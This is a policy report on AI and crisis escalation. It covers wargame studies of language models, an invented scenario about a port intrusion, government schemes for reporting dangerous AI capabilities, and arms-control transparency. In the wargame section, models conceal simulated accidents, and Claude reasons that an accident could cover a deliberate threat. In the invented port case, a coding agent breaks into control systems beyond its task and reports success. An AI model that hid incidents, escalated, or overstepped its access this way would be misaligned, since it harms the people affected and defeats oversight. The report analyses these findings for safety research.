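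At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. However, Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

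The accidents bear most directly on incident reporting. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that side was told that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The program prompted models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Claude once reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. Opponents read accidents as signs of an aggressive character. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule raised to all-out war.

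There are good reasons to treat these figures with caution. Payne's rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side escalated further, and in one storyline, players were warned that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The accident rule also applied only to moves that were already nuclear, so an opponent who read an accident as aggression was usually close to right. A commercial agent going astray in peacetime would be much more ambiguous.

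Neither experiment included people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese crews. They had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

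GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models did not behave more like the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models were poor at simulating particular kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, and the simulated team discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony".

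### How far the simulations apply to real decisions

The results depend heavily on how researchers pose the question. Jensen and colleagues put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models, varying the country concerned and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. A version of Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

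These percentages are of single answers, whereas Payne's 95% is of whole games in which either side might use a weapon on any turn, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, they give very different impressions of how dangerous the models are. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, because real leaders have advisers, allies, voters and families, and know that the missiles are real.

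Simulations are better at exposing weaknesses that a buyer can then test for. In the Jensen study, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. An official who asks once and gets a confident recommendation would not know that asking again might have produced a different one. A defence ministry could check for this in an afternoon, even if it doubts the value of wargames. Payne's simulated accidents similarly show that one side can conceal an accident, and the other misread it, without being instructed to. They do not show whether human governments would do the same, though governments have at least as many reasons to hide an embarrassing fault.

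### Why AI might also calm a crisis

Rivera and colleagues summarise the arguments for using models in this work. Models can process more information than people can, and faster. They may help key officials communicate, and they may be less prone to decisions driven by emotion. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that AI could improve intelligence-gathering. Many past crises grew worse because one side misjudged the other, as Washington misjudged China in 1950, and a tool that noticed a neglected warning could have helped a great deal.

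The simulations offer some support. In the game where players were told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by pulling its forces back instead of attacking. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a game without a deadline, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were roughly right about two-thirds of the time. But the models could also be badly wrong at critical moments. Gemini took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as evidence that it was bluffing, just before GPT-5.2 launched its largest attack.

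Better analysis helps only if the relevant facts are in the data. AI can compare thousands of satellite pictures and detect that a fleet has not loaded ammunition, which is evidence against an attack. But if the truth about an intrusion is in a company's records in another country that the AI doesn't have, faster analysis will only produce the wrong conclusion sooner. The time AI saves is also useful only if leaders spend it checking, and they could just as easily use it to act earlier.

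### An attack on shared computing

The fourth route starts with a deliberate attack whose effects go further than the attacker intended. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has studied the closest precedent, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities, which he calls "entanglement". Nuclear-armed states need satellites, radars and communication links to detect an attack and send orders to their forces, and many of these systems also serve conventional forces.

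Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, describes a scenario in which one side in a conventional war destroys an early-warning satellite because it is tracking that side's conventional missiles. The attacker has no nuclear purpose, but the victim has lost part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming and may fear that one is about to follow. If the victim plans to launch its own nuclear missiles on warning, it may feel that it must use them before it loses them. Acton calls the original strike an "incidental attack". Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls one of the resulting dangers "misinterpreted warning".

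Acton argues that the risk is growing because non-nuclear weapons can reach more of these systems, war plans increasingly include attacks on them, and the United States relies more on dual-use systems while keeping fewer spares. The simplest remedy is for each side's military to understand the problem in advance. A planner who knows that a satellite is dual-use may decide not to attack it, and a victim who knows this may consider a less alarming explanation for its loss.

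Extending Acton's idea from nuclear forces to commercial clouds is an analogy, but the structure is similar. An attacker might disable a data centre to hurt its enemy's economy, not knowing that the building also runs military logistics. Or it might target the military customer and accidentally shut down a hospital. In both cases, the attacker doesn't know who else depends on the building, and the victim doesn't know which effects were intentional. The stakes are usually lower than with an early-warning satellite, and a well-designed cloud service can move work to another site. However, a data centre can have thousands of unrelated customers, which few satellites do.

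States at war now attack commercial data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), Iran sent swarms of drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf the day after the first US and Israeli strikes on its territory. More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and the company had told customers to move their data to other regions. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers in the UAE and Bahrain had permanently lost data.

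In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran is the only source for the extent of the damage. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) gives the stated reason as retaliation for American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in Iran.

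That reason, one civilian target in return for another, would apply even if Amazon had no military customer in the building. Amazon supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, but this does not show that the Gulf sites did any military work. The strikes are good evidence that data centres have become targets and that the damage to civilians can be lasting. They do not show that entanglement has caused escalation, because the war had already begun and Iran attacked the sites on purpose.

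### The port case

The following case is invented. It combines several of the routes in a single night.

States A and B dispute the waters between them. A's navy is holding an exercise 150 kilometres from B's main port, which handles containers and stores fuel for B's fleet. A software company in A, the developer, sells a coding agent that writes and repairs software with little supervision. Thousands of businesses use the agent through a commercial cloud. A's navy has licensed the same agent to maintain its supply software, and runs its copy on a closed network inside one of the cloud company's data centres. B's intelligence service knows about the licence from a public contract notice, but does not know about the closed network.

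Two months earlier, the developer found in tests that the agent could break into industrial control systems without human help. The developer added a filter but did not tell any government. A and B have no agreed way of warning each other about AI incidents.

Around midnight, an engineer at a shipping firm in A asks the agent to restore a broken feed of docking times from B's port, and goes home. The port's server rejects the agent's requests. At 01:00 the agent finds a flaw in the login page. The filter doesn't stop it from using the flaw to enter the port-control network, which assigns berths and directs the cranes. The agent changes a setting and restarts a server. Every crane in the port stops, but the feed works again, so the agent leaves the connection open and reports success.

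By 02:00 the port's night staff have tried the usual repairs. At 03:00 they discover a login from abroad and call B's national cyber centre. Nobody in A has noticed anything.

At 04:00 the cyber centre traces the connection to a data centre in A and finds the agent's name in the logs. An analyst remembers the contract notice and correctly reports that A's navy uses this agent. Around the same time, the developer's monitoring software flags odd activity on a customer's account, and the employee on call files it as a routine fault.

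At 05:00 A's fleet turns towards the coast. The turn has been in the exercise plan for weeks, but B has never seen the plan. B's defence minister asks an AI analysis tool to interpret the reports. The tool has many past examples of state attacks but none of a commercial agent going astray, and it rates a coordinated naval operation as the most likely explanation. The minister has twenty minutes before a cabinet meeting and reads only the first paragraph of the tool's response.

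At 06:00 B puts its navy on alert and switches on the radars that guide its coastal missiles. A's fleet commander detects them. A's government, which has heard nothing about the port, sees no reason for the threat and tells the commander to prepare for combat.

At 07:00, B's foreign ministry summons A's ambassador and demands an end to the attack. The ambassador calls home, and the defence ministry asks the navy, which checks its own copy of the agent and finds nothing wrong. A denies everything in good faith, but a guilty government would have given the same denial.

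At 08:00 the developer works out whose network the agent has entered and suspends the customer's account. The developer's lawyers advise it to say nothing until they have established the facts, and nobody at the company knows which ministry to call. In B, the intruder disappears from the port network an hour after the diplomatic protest, as though A had called it off.

At 09:00 B's cabinet, looking for a response that will kill nobody, orders a cyberattack on the cooling system of the data centre the intrusion came from. The whole building shuts down, including the machines that hold several hospitals' records and those that run the navy's supply software.

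By 10:00 doctors in A cannot see their patients' records, and the fleet has lost track of its fuel and ammunition while missile radars follow its ships. A's leaders conclude that B has begun a planned attack. The fleet commander asks for permission to destroy the radars.

An invented case can't show how likely such a night is. The chain of events would have stopped if the port had kept its crane controls off the internet, or if B's cabinet had waited a day. But at most points, somebody already knew something that would have changed the next decision.

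| What B did not know | Who knew it | Since when | When B needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could break into control systems without human help | The developer | Two months earlier | 04:00, on finding the agent's name |
| The navy's copy ran on a closed network | A's navy and the cloud company | Since installation | 04:00, on suspecting the navy |
| The fleet's turn was part of the exercise | A's navy | Weeks earlier | 05:00, on seeing the turn |
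| The agent was working for a shipping firm | The firm and the developer, in their records | Midnight | 07:00, on hearing A's denial |
| Hospitals and the fleet relied on the data centre | The cloud company | Before the exercise | 09:00, on choosing a target |

A's government did not know the first or the fourth of these facts either, so it could not have explained the intrusion when B's protest arrived at 07:00, even if it had wanted to.

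## Reporting dangerous capabilities to one's own government

The developer in the port case had no duty to tell A's government what its tests had found, and nobody at the company knew which ministry to call. A domestic reporting scheme has to establish that duty and specify whom developers should contact before anything goes wrong.

A detailed American plan for such a scheme, "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities", appeared in 2024. It uses "dual-use" in the narrower US sense, to mean capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The planners interviewed 66 experts, many of whom said existing definitions of these capabilities were too vague to act on.

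### How a report would travel

Whoever first has evidence of the capability, called the finder, sends a capability report to a coordinator, preferably a single government office. The finder will usually be the developer's testing team, but it could be a contractor, an independent security researcher or a government tester. The report identifies the model and describes the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, because defenders don't need them and a thief could use them to build a competing system.

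The coordinator then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should see it. The plan adapts a method that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, uses for software flaws. Staff choose an action, such as "track", "attend" or "act", instead of calculating a severity score. They would still have to agree on what the categories mean, since one official might take "high" risk to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

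Each type of danger would have its own working group of agencies, companies and outside experts, led by the agency that knows the field best. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, the health department on biological weapons and the nuclear security agency on nuclear ones. The coordinator would handle any danger that no agency clearly covers, such as a model that evades human control. The most severe threats would go to the President and the National Security Council.

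The planners expected the office to need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They assumed most reports would come from five to ten companies, each testing its models roughly once a quarter. If the public sent in many weak reports, the office would need a quick way to put reports from known testers first.

In the plan's main example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and the developer tightens security around the model's weights. The government and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several industries so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. The example is optimistic because it gives defenders a full year and assumes that operators install the fixes.

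In the port case, A's cyber agency would have received a report well before the naval exercise. The agency could have tested the developer's filter and might have found that it did not block the agent's access to control systems. The agency would also have had a contact at the company. But the report would not have revealed that a shipping firm was using the agent that night, and B would still have known none of this.

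### Why a capability is harder to fix than a software flaw

The plan is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows it time to write a patch, often 90 days, before publishing the details. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator contacts all the companies. Users get a fix at about the same time as attackers learn about the flaw.

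A dangerous capability can't be patched the way a software flaw can. The developer can restrict access to the model or train it to refuse certain requests, but the same ability is often what makes the model useful. Lasting defences lie outside the model. If a model can design a dangerous virus that existing checks would miss, companies that make DNA to order need better ways of screening their orders. If a model can break into pumps and cranes, thousands of operators have to repair their own equipment.

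Other developers will probably reach the same capability. A software maker can remove a flaw permanently, but restricting one model only delays access to the capability until somebody trains another model that has it. The plan therefore works only if hostile groups either do not know that the capability exists or cannot obtain a model that has it. Both conditions soon fail once a developer releases the weights of such a model.

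Publishing a dangerous capability may tell attackers what to look for long before the people at risk can do anything about it. Software flaws are different, because a researcher's threat to publish one puts useful pressure on a company that is slow to fix it.

### What should trigger a report

The simplest trigger for reporting is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

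A company can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on), and then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the reporting threshold. With 18 trillion tokens it needs 1.08 × 10²⁶, so the company has to report it, although the two models may behave almost identically.

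Developers can measure training compute without running dangerous experiments, and the figure is hard to dispute. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Users can also add abilities after training by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to other software.

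A test result is closer to what defenders need to know than the cost of a training run. If a model can break into a copy of a port's control network, the port's owners need to know that however much the model cost to train. But a poor test can miss an ability that a more skilful user would bring out, and one company's tests may not work on another's models. If the score that triggers a report is public, a developer can adjust its model to stay just below it, but if it is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is sensible.

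Expert judgement can catch dangers that nobody has written a test for. But experts disagree, and a vague duty to report anything worrying will lead nervous companies to report too much and others to report nothing. A workable scheme could use all three triggers. Compute would determine which developers must run tests, test results would determine what they must report, and experts would have a way to raise anything the tests missed.

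### When to report, and who may do it

Earlier reports give defenders more time. Tests partway through training give the longest warning, though the model may still change. Tests just before release are more accurate but leave less time. After release, an attacker may discover the ability first. Some of the experts behind the 2024 plan worried about small improvements that never trigger a report individually but together make a model dangerous. They wanted the government to eventually monitor leading developers continuously.

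The right amount of warning depends on who has to respond. Thirty days may be enough for a large software company to fix its browser, but probably not for a water company that has to shut down a plant before it can update the pumps.

Developers should not be the only ones able to report, because they have commercial reasons to play down a danger. Employees and hired testers may know more than the government, but in 2024 many had signed confidentiality agreements and had no legal protection if they broke them. Some also risked breaking the law through the testing itself. A tester who got a model to produce nuclear weapons information might break the laws on nuclear secrets, and someone who made an illegal drug to check that a model's recipe worked would commit a crime.

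The plan would protect employees from retaliation and exempt companies' trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. It would also promise companies that reporting a danger would not expose them to regulatory liability. That last protection could go too far if it also excused the conduct behind the danger, because a developer could then escape the consequences of a careless release by reporting the danger the day before.

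### American reporting rules before Mythos

The 2023 order required developers of models above its threshold to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. This duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which officials had previously used mostly for limited surveys of the defence industry, so it was doubtful whether the Act could support permanent reporting. The office that received the reports was also badly placed to share them widely with other agencies.

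President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. This ended the federal duty to report. Some states now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but these set out general policies and don't replace a private warning to the government about a particular model.

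Testing agreements survived the change of government. Under such an agreement, a developer gives a government institute access to a model before release, and the institute runs its own tests. The government can then find dangerous capabilities itself instead of relying on the company's account, and it can use classified knowledge of weapons that the company lacks. Leading companies promised the British government this kind of access in 2023, although Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

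The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to the accountancy firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers. These agreements work best while developers and officials get on well, because developers can leave them.

### How Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos

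On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, under a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that make or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code first. Anthropic also said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

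This resembled the 2024 plan in that the developer was the finder, and defenders got a head start along with the tool they needed. But Anthropic did the coordinator's job itself and chose most of the recipients. A small utility not on the list had to wait for its suppliers to send patches. Announcing the model also told potential attackers that the capability existed, so the head start depended entirely on keeping attackers away from Mythos and any similar model.

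The warning was well founded. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that by 13 May, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told American banks to prepare for large-scale AI-enabled attacks. Singer also expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon, which would leave defenders far less time than the year allowed in the 2024 plan's example.

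The case shows that a company can warn its government and many defenders without being legally required to. It is weaker evidence that other companies would do the same, because Anthropic gained publicity and influential partners from the disclosure. A developer whose model was dangerous but commercially unremarkable would have less to gain.

### The 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order is an attempt to strengthen the country's defences after models like Mythos exposed serious weaknesses, but it does not require companies to share information about their latest models.

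*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also requires officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and the developer and the government choose those partners together.

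The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help the small organisations that had to wait in April.

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute | Score on a classified test of cyber abilities |
| Main dangers | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
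| What developers provide | Information, including test results | Access to the model |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |

The new trigger is better because it measures an ability directly. NYU Stern's analysis calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than the 2023 order. But the new order's review process covers only cyber abilities, so it offers no equivalent route for a developer whose model could help design a pathogen. The review period is also short. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

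Officials had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse and until 1 August to design the test and the access framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they finalised the framework in August but did not publish it.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview of the framework, and that groups on the left and right wanted it published. It was still secret in mid-October, and small developers who had not seen it could hardly follow its reporting procedure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

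Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Just Security, an online legal journal, argues that the administration could not have imposed it without statutory authority. But the government can apply pressure in other ways.

About a week after signing the order, the administration banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

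The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both episodes as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reaches much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

They are probably right about how the system works in practice. Two interventions within a month would make any developer hesitate to refuse a request. This is a problem for capability reporting because a developer that reports a dangerous ability may lose part of its market without knowing what standard it failed, even though it would have broken no published rule by staying silent. A clear legal duty would at least hold honest and silent developers to the same standard.

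The White House took a different approach in September, when six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, have internal and external reviewers check those controls, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work. Reports under the accord go to the company's own board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling the accord only "a start". Better internal checks may help companies find more dangerous capabilities, but the accord creates no new duty to report them to the government.

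### When the government wants to use the capability

A government that learns of a powerful new way to break into computers may want to use it. The 2026 order strengthens this concern because, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes, an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides which models are covered, rather than a civilian body. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that two days after Trump signed the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described models such as Mythos as "cyber weapons". Michael was urging companies to be careful with them, but the phrase shows how easily officials can see a capability report as news about a weapon.

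The United States has faced the same conflict over software flaws. An agency that finds an unknown flaw can tell the software's maker, which protects all its users, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and in April hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, criminals or state hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

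In November 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose newly discovered security flaws or keep them secret. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies involved. They weigh the danger to users against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and consider the effects on business and foreign relations. A board that includes both civilian departments and intelligence agencies then decides. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders each year. The rules generally favour disclosure but allow exceptions, such as for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners. The public cannot check individual decisions.

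A similar board for AI capabilities would give civilian agencies a say, but it would face a different choice. A government that keeps a software flaw for spying has to leave it unpatched, whereas it can use the same model to repair its own networks and attack a rival's at the same time. It would still have to decide whether to disclose each flaw the model finds. If the NSA used early access to Mythos to search common software, that decision might come up thousands of times, too often for a board built to discuss flaws individually.

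The order leaves this largely unresolved. The clearinghouse's job is to get flaws fixed, but the order does not rule out keeping a flaw secret for intelligence work. It also allows limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but any limits would presumably be in the unpublished framework.

The best protection would be to send capability reports to a civilian coordinator that must pass them to defenders within a fixed time, whatever the intelligence agencies think. The 2024 plan also suggests agreements under which agencies promise to use a company's information only for stated purposes. Both measures would still allow the NSA to take part, and its experts may understand an attack better than anyone in a civilian office. But they would stop the NSA from delaying a warning while it decides whether to keep the capability to itself.

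Refusing to report would not keep the capability from the military for long, since armed forces can buy commercial models once they are on sale, but early reporting can give them a head start. Foreign governments can also read the order, and will see that American officials may receive the most capable models up to a month before banks and power companies do, and that a spy agency decides which models qualify.

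## Telling rival states about capabilities without exposing military secrets

In the port case, B's analysts suspected A's navy partly because they did not know that the navy's copy of the agent ran on a closed network. A could have told them months earlier, but a full account would have named the data centre that housed the network. A planner in B could then have worked out that one cyberattack on that data centre would leave A's fleet unable to track its fuel.

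Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between openness and safety, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, helps explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides money. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A government that describes its AI to a rival runs the same kind of risk, with or without a treaty.

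### The condition for a deal

Coe and Vaynman set out the trade-off in a mathematical model. Suppose a state has promised not to build a certain weapon, and its rival watches for cheating. In each period the rival has a chance *p* of catching a secret programme that has not yet succeeded. Cheating costs *k*, has a chance λ of producing the weapon in that period, and brings a gain *G* if it does. Keeping the promise earns a reward *R*, which the cheat loses if the rival catches it or if the weapon appears. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will keep its promise if

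[λ + *p*(1 − λ)] × *R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of a 10% chance of success, a cost of 1, a reward of 10 and a weapon worth 60, the condition becomes 1 + 9*p* ≥ 5, so the rival needs at least a 44% chance of catching a cheat in each period. If the weapon were worth 80, the rival would need a 67% chance.

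This minimum is the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. The more a state opens up, the more its rival learns about how to attack or outbuild it, and beyond some point the rival would gain more by using that information than by keeping the deal. If the rival can reach the minimum with its own spies and satellites, the two states can agree without inspections. If it cannot, a deal is possible only when

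openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness the monitored state can safely allow

Suppose inspections become dangerous to the host once they give the rival more than a 60% chance of detection. The two states can then agree to ban the weapon worth 60 but not the weapon worth 80.

In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could safely let them look as closely as they liked. The obstacle to an agreement is therefore the other information inspectors would see, rather than distrust alone.

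Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. United Nations inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to the palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

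The paper's other cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off matters in large arms races. It is harder to show that the trade-off decided any one negotiation, because governments also had domestic reasons to refuse. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that social unrest or a change of leader can create enough uncertainty to make rivals willing to sign an agreement.

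### Why the condition is hard to meet for AI

According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring has to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to something civilian. All of this is true of a trained AI model. Its owner can copy it in minutes and run it wherever there are enough chips, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, which Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability. A rival would therefore have to inspect a model very closely to be confident about what it was doing.

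Close inspection is risky when other secrets are kept in the same place. An inspector checking a commercial data centre for a banned military model would also see how the building is guarded and cooled, and might discover which other agencies rent space there. Sharing systems with civilian users saves armed forces money, but they then can't open the civilian part to a rival without some risk to the military part.

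The trade-off is milder for some activities than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants and is hard to disguise, whereas a state could assemble bombs at any of its military bases and pass off the work as ordinary explosives testing. Training the largest AI models is more like producing nuclear material, because it needs big data centres that use a lot of power. Adapting a finished model for military use is more like assembling bombs. Two rivals might therefore agree to notify each other of very large training runs, even if neither would let the other examine how its army uses the resulting models.

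A voluntary notice has to achieve less than a treaty, since it only has to leave the recipient better informed than before. But the danger to the sender is much the same. Coe and Vaynman point out that voluntary reports can let a reader infer things the sender left out. For example, if a government publishes test results for nine of its ten military models, its rivals will want to know about the tenth.

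### Disclosures from least to most revealing

In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop at which people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed confidence-building measures for foundation models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines, incident sharing, model documentation, watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content, joint testing, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and tests.

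Watermarks deal with forgery rather than capability. They could help a government expose a fake video like the one from March 2022 that showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. But forgers can remove some image watermarks just by compressing the file.

The table ranks the measures that concern capability, together with policy statements and site inspections. The order is approximate because a detailed test method can reveal more than a carefully staged exercise.

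| Disclosure | What a rival learns | What it proves | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Who approves military AI, and under what rules | That the government has made a public promise | Ignore the policy |
| Model documentation | Intended uses, known limits, some test findings | Little, unless outsiders can use the model | Leave out abilities or exaggerate them |
| Shared test methods | How the state checks its systems, and what worries it | That it knows how to run the tests | Publish the tests but skip them |
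| Joint exercise | Emergency procedures, and who takes decisions | That officials can work together on the day | Act more cautiously than real orders would require |
| Test results | What a model can and cannot do | How one version performed, if the figures are true | Choose flattering tests, or have the model underperform |
| Tests on each other's models | Abilities the owner may not have noticed | What the supplied model can do | Supply a different or weakened model |
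| Site inspection | Equipment, scale, security and perhaps customers | What is in the building that day | Do the work elsewhere |

**Policy statements** reveal almost no secrets. Shoker and colleagues suggest making them more specific than a list of principles. A government could publish minimum performance standards or name the officials who must approve a worrying system. It could reveal even less by listing only the capabilities that need extra approval. The American defence department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, does some of this. A rival that knows the rules can notice when behaviour departs from them. But governments can change their rules quickly, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

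**Model documentation** usually means a system card, which describes what a model is for, where it fails and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. It reveals some of what a model can do without revealing how to build it. Shoker and colleagues would have cards for military systems also cover the risk that operators trust the system too much, which would help outsiders understand an accident. They mention a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon. Specialists disagreed about that description because outsiders could not tell how much the drone had done on its own.

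Outsiders often can't check a model card, and a rival state has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate its capabilities. A card may also describe the base model rather than the adapted version in use. A navy could publish an accurate card and then retrain the model a week later.

**Shared test methods** can suit even rival states, because making a model safer is partly separate from making it more powerful. AI companies already publish some of their safety tests while keeping their training methods secret. Two armed forces could likewise agree on how to test whether a vehicle-recognition model still works in a desert, without saying which vehicles they are looking for.

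Tests for weapons knowledge are harder to share because the questions may contain dangerous information, and American export rules restrict sharing some of it with foreigners. Many companies avoid the problem by testing only with material that isn't export-controlled. Publishing a test is also risky because a developer can train its model on the answers.

**Joint exercises** show how people behave, which documents can't. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis together. NATO's cyber defence centre runs a larger exercise called Locked Shields, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. The workshop's participants thought Locked Shields could include foundation models.

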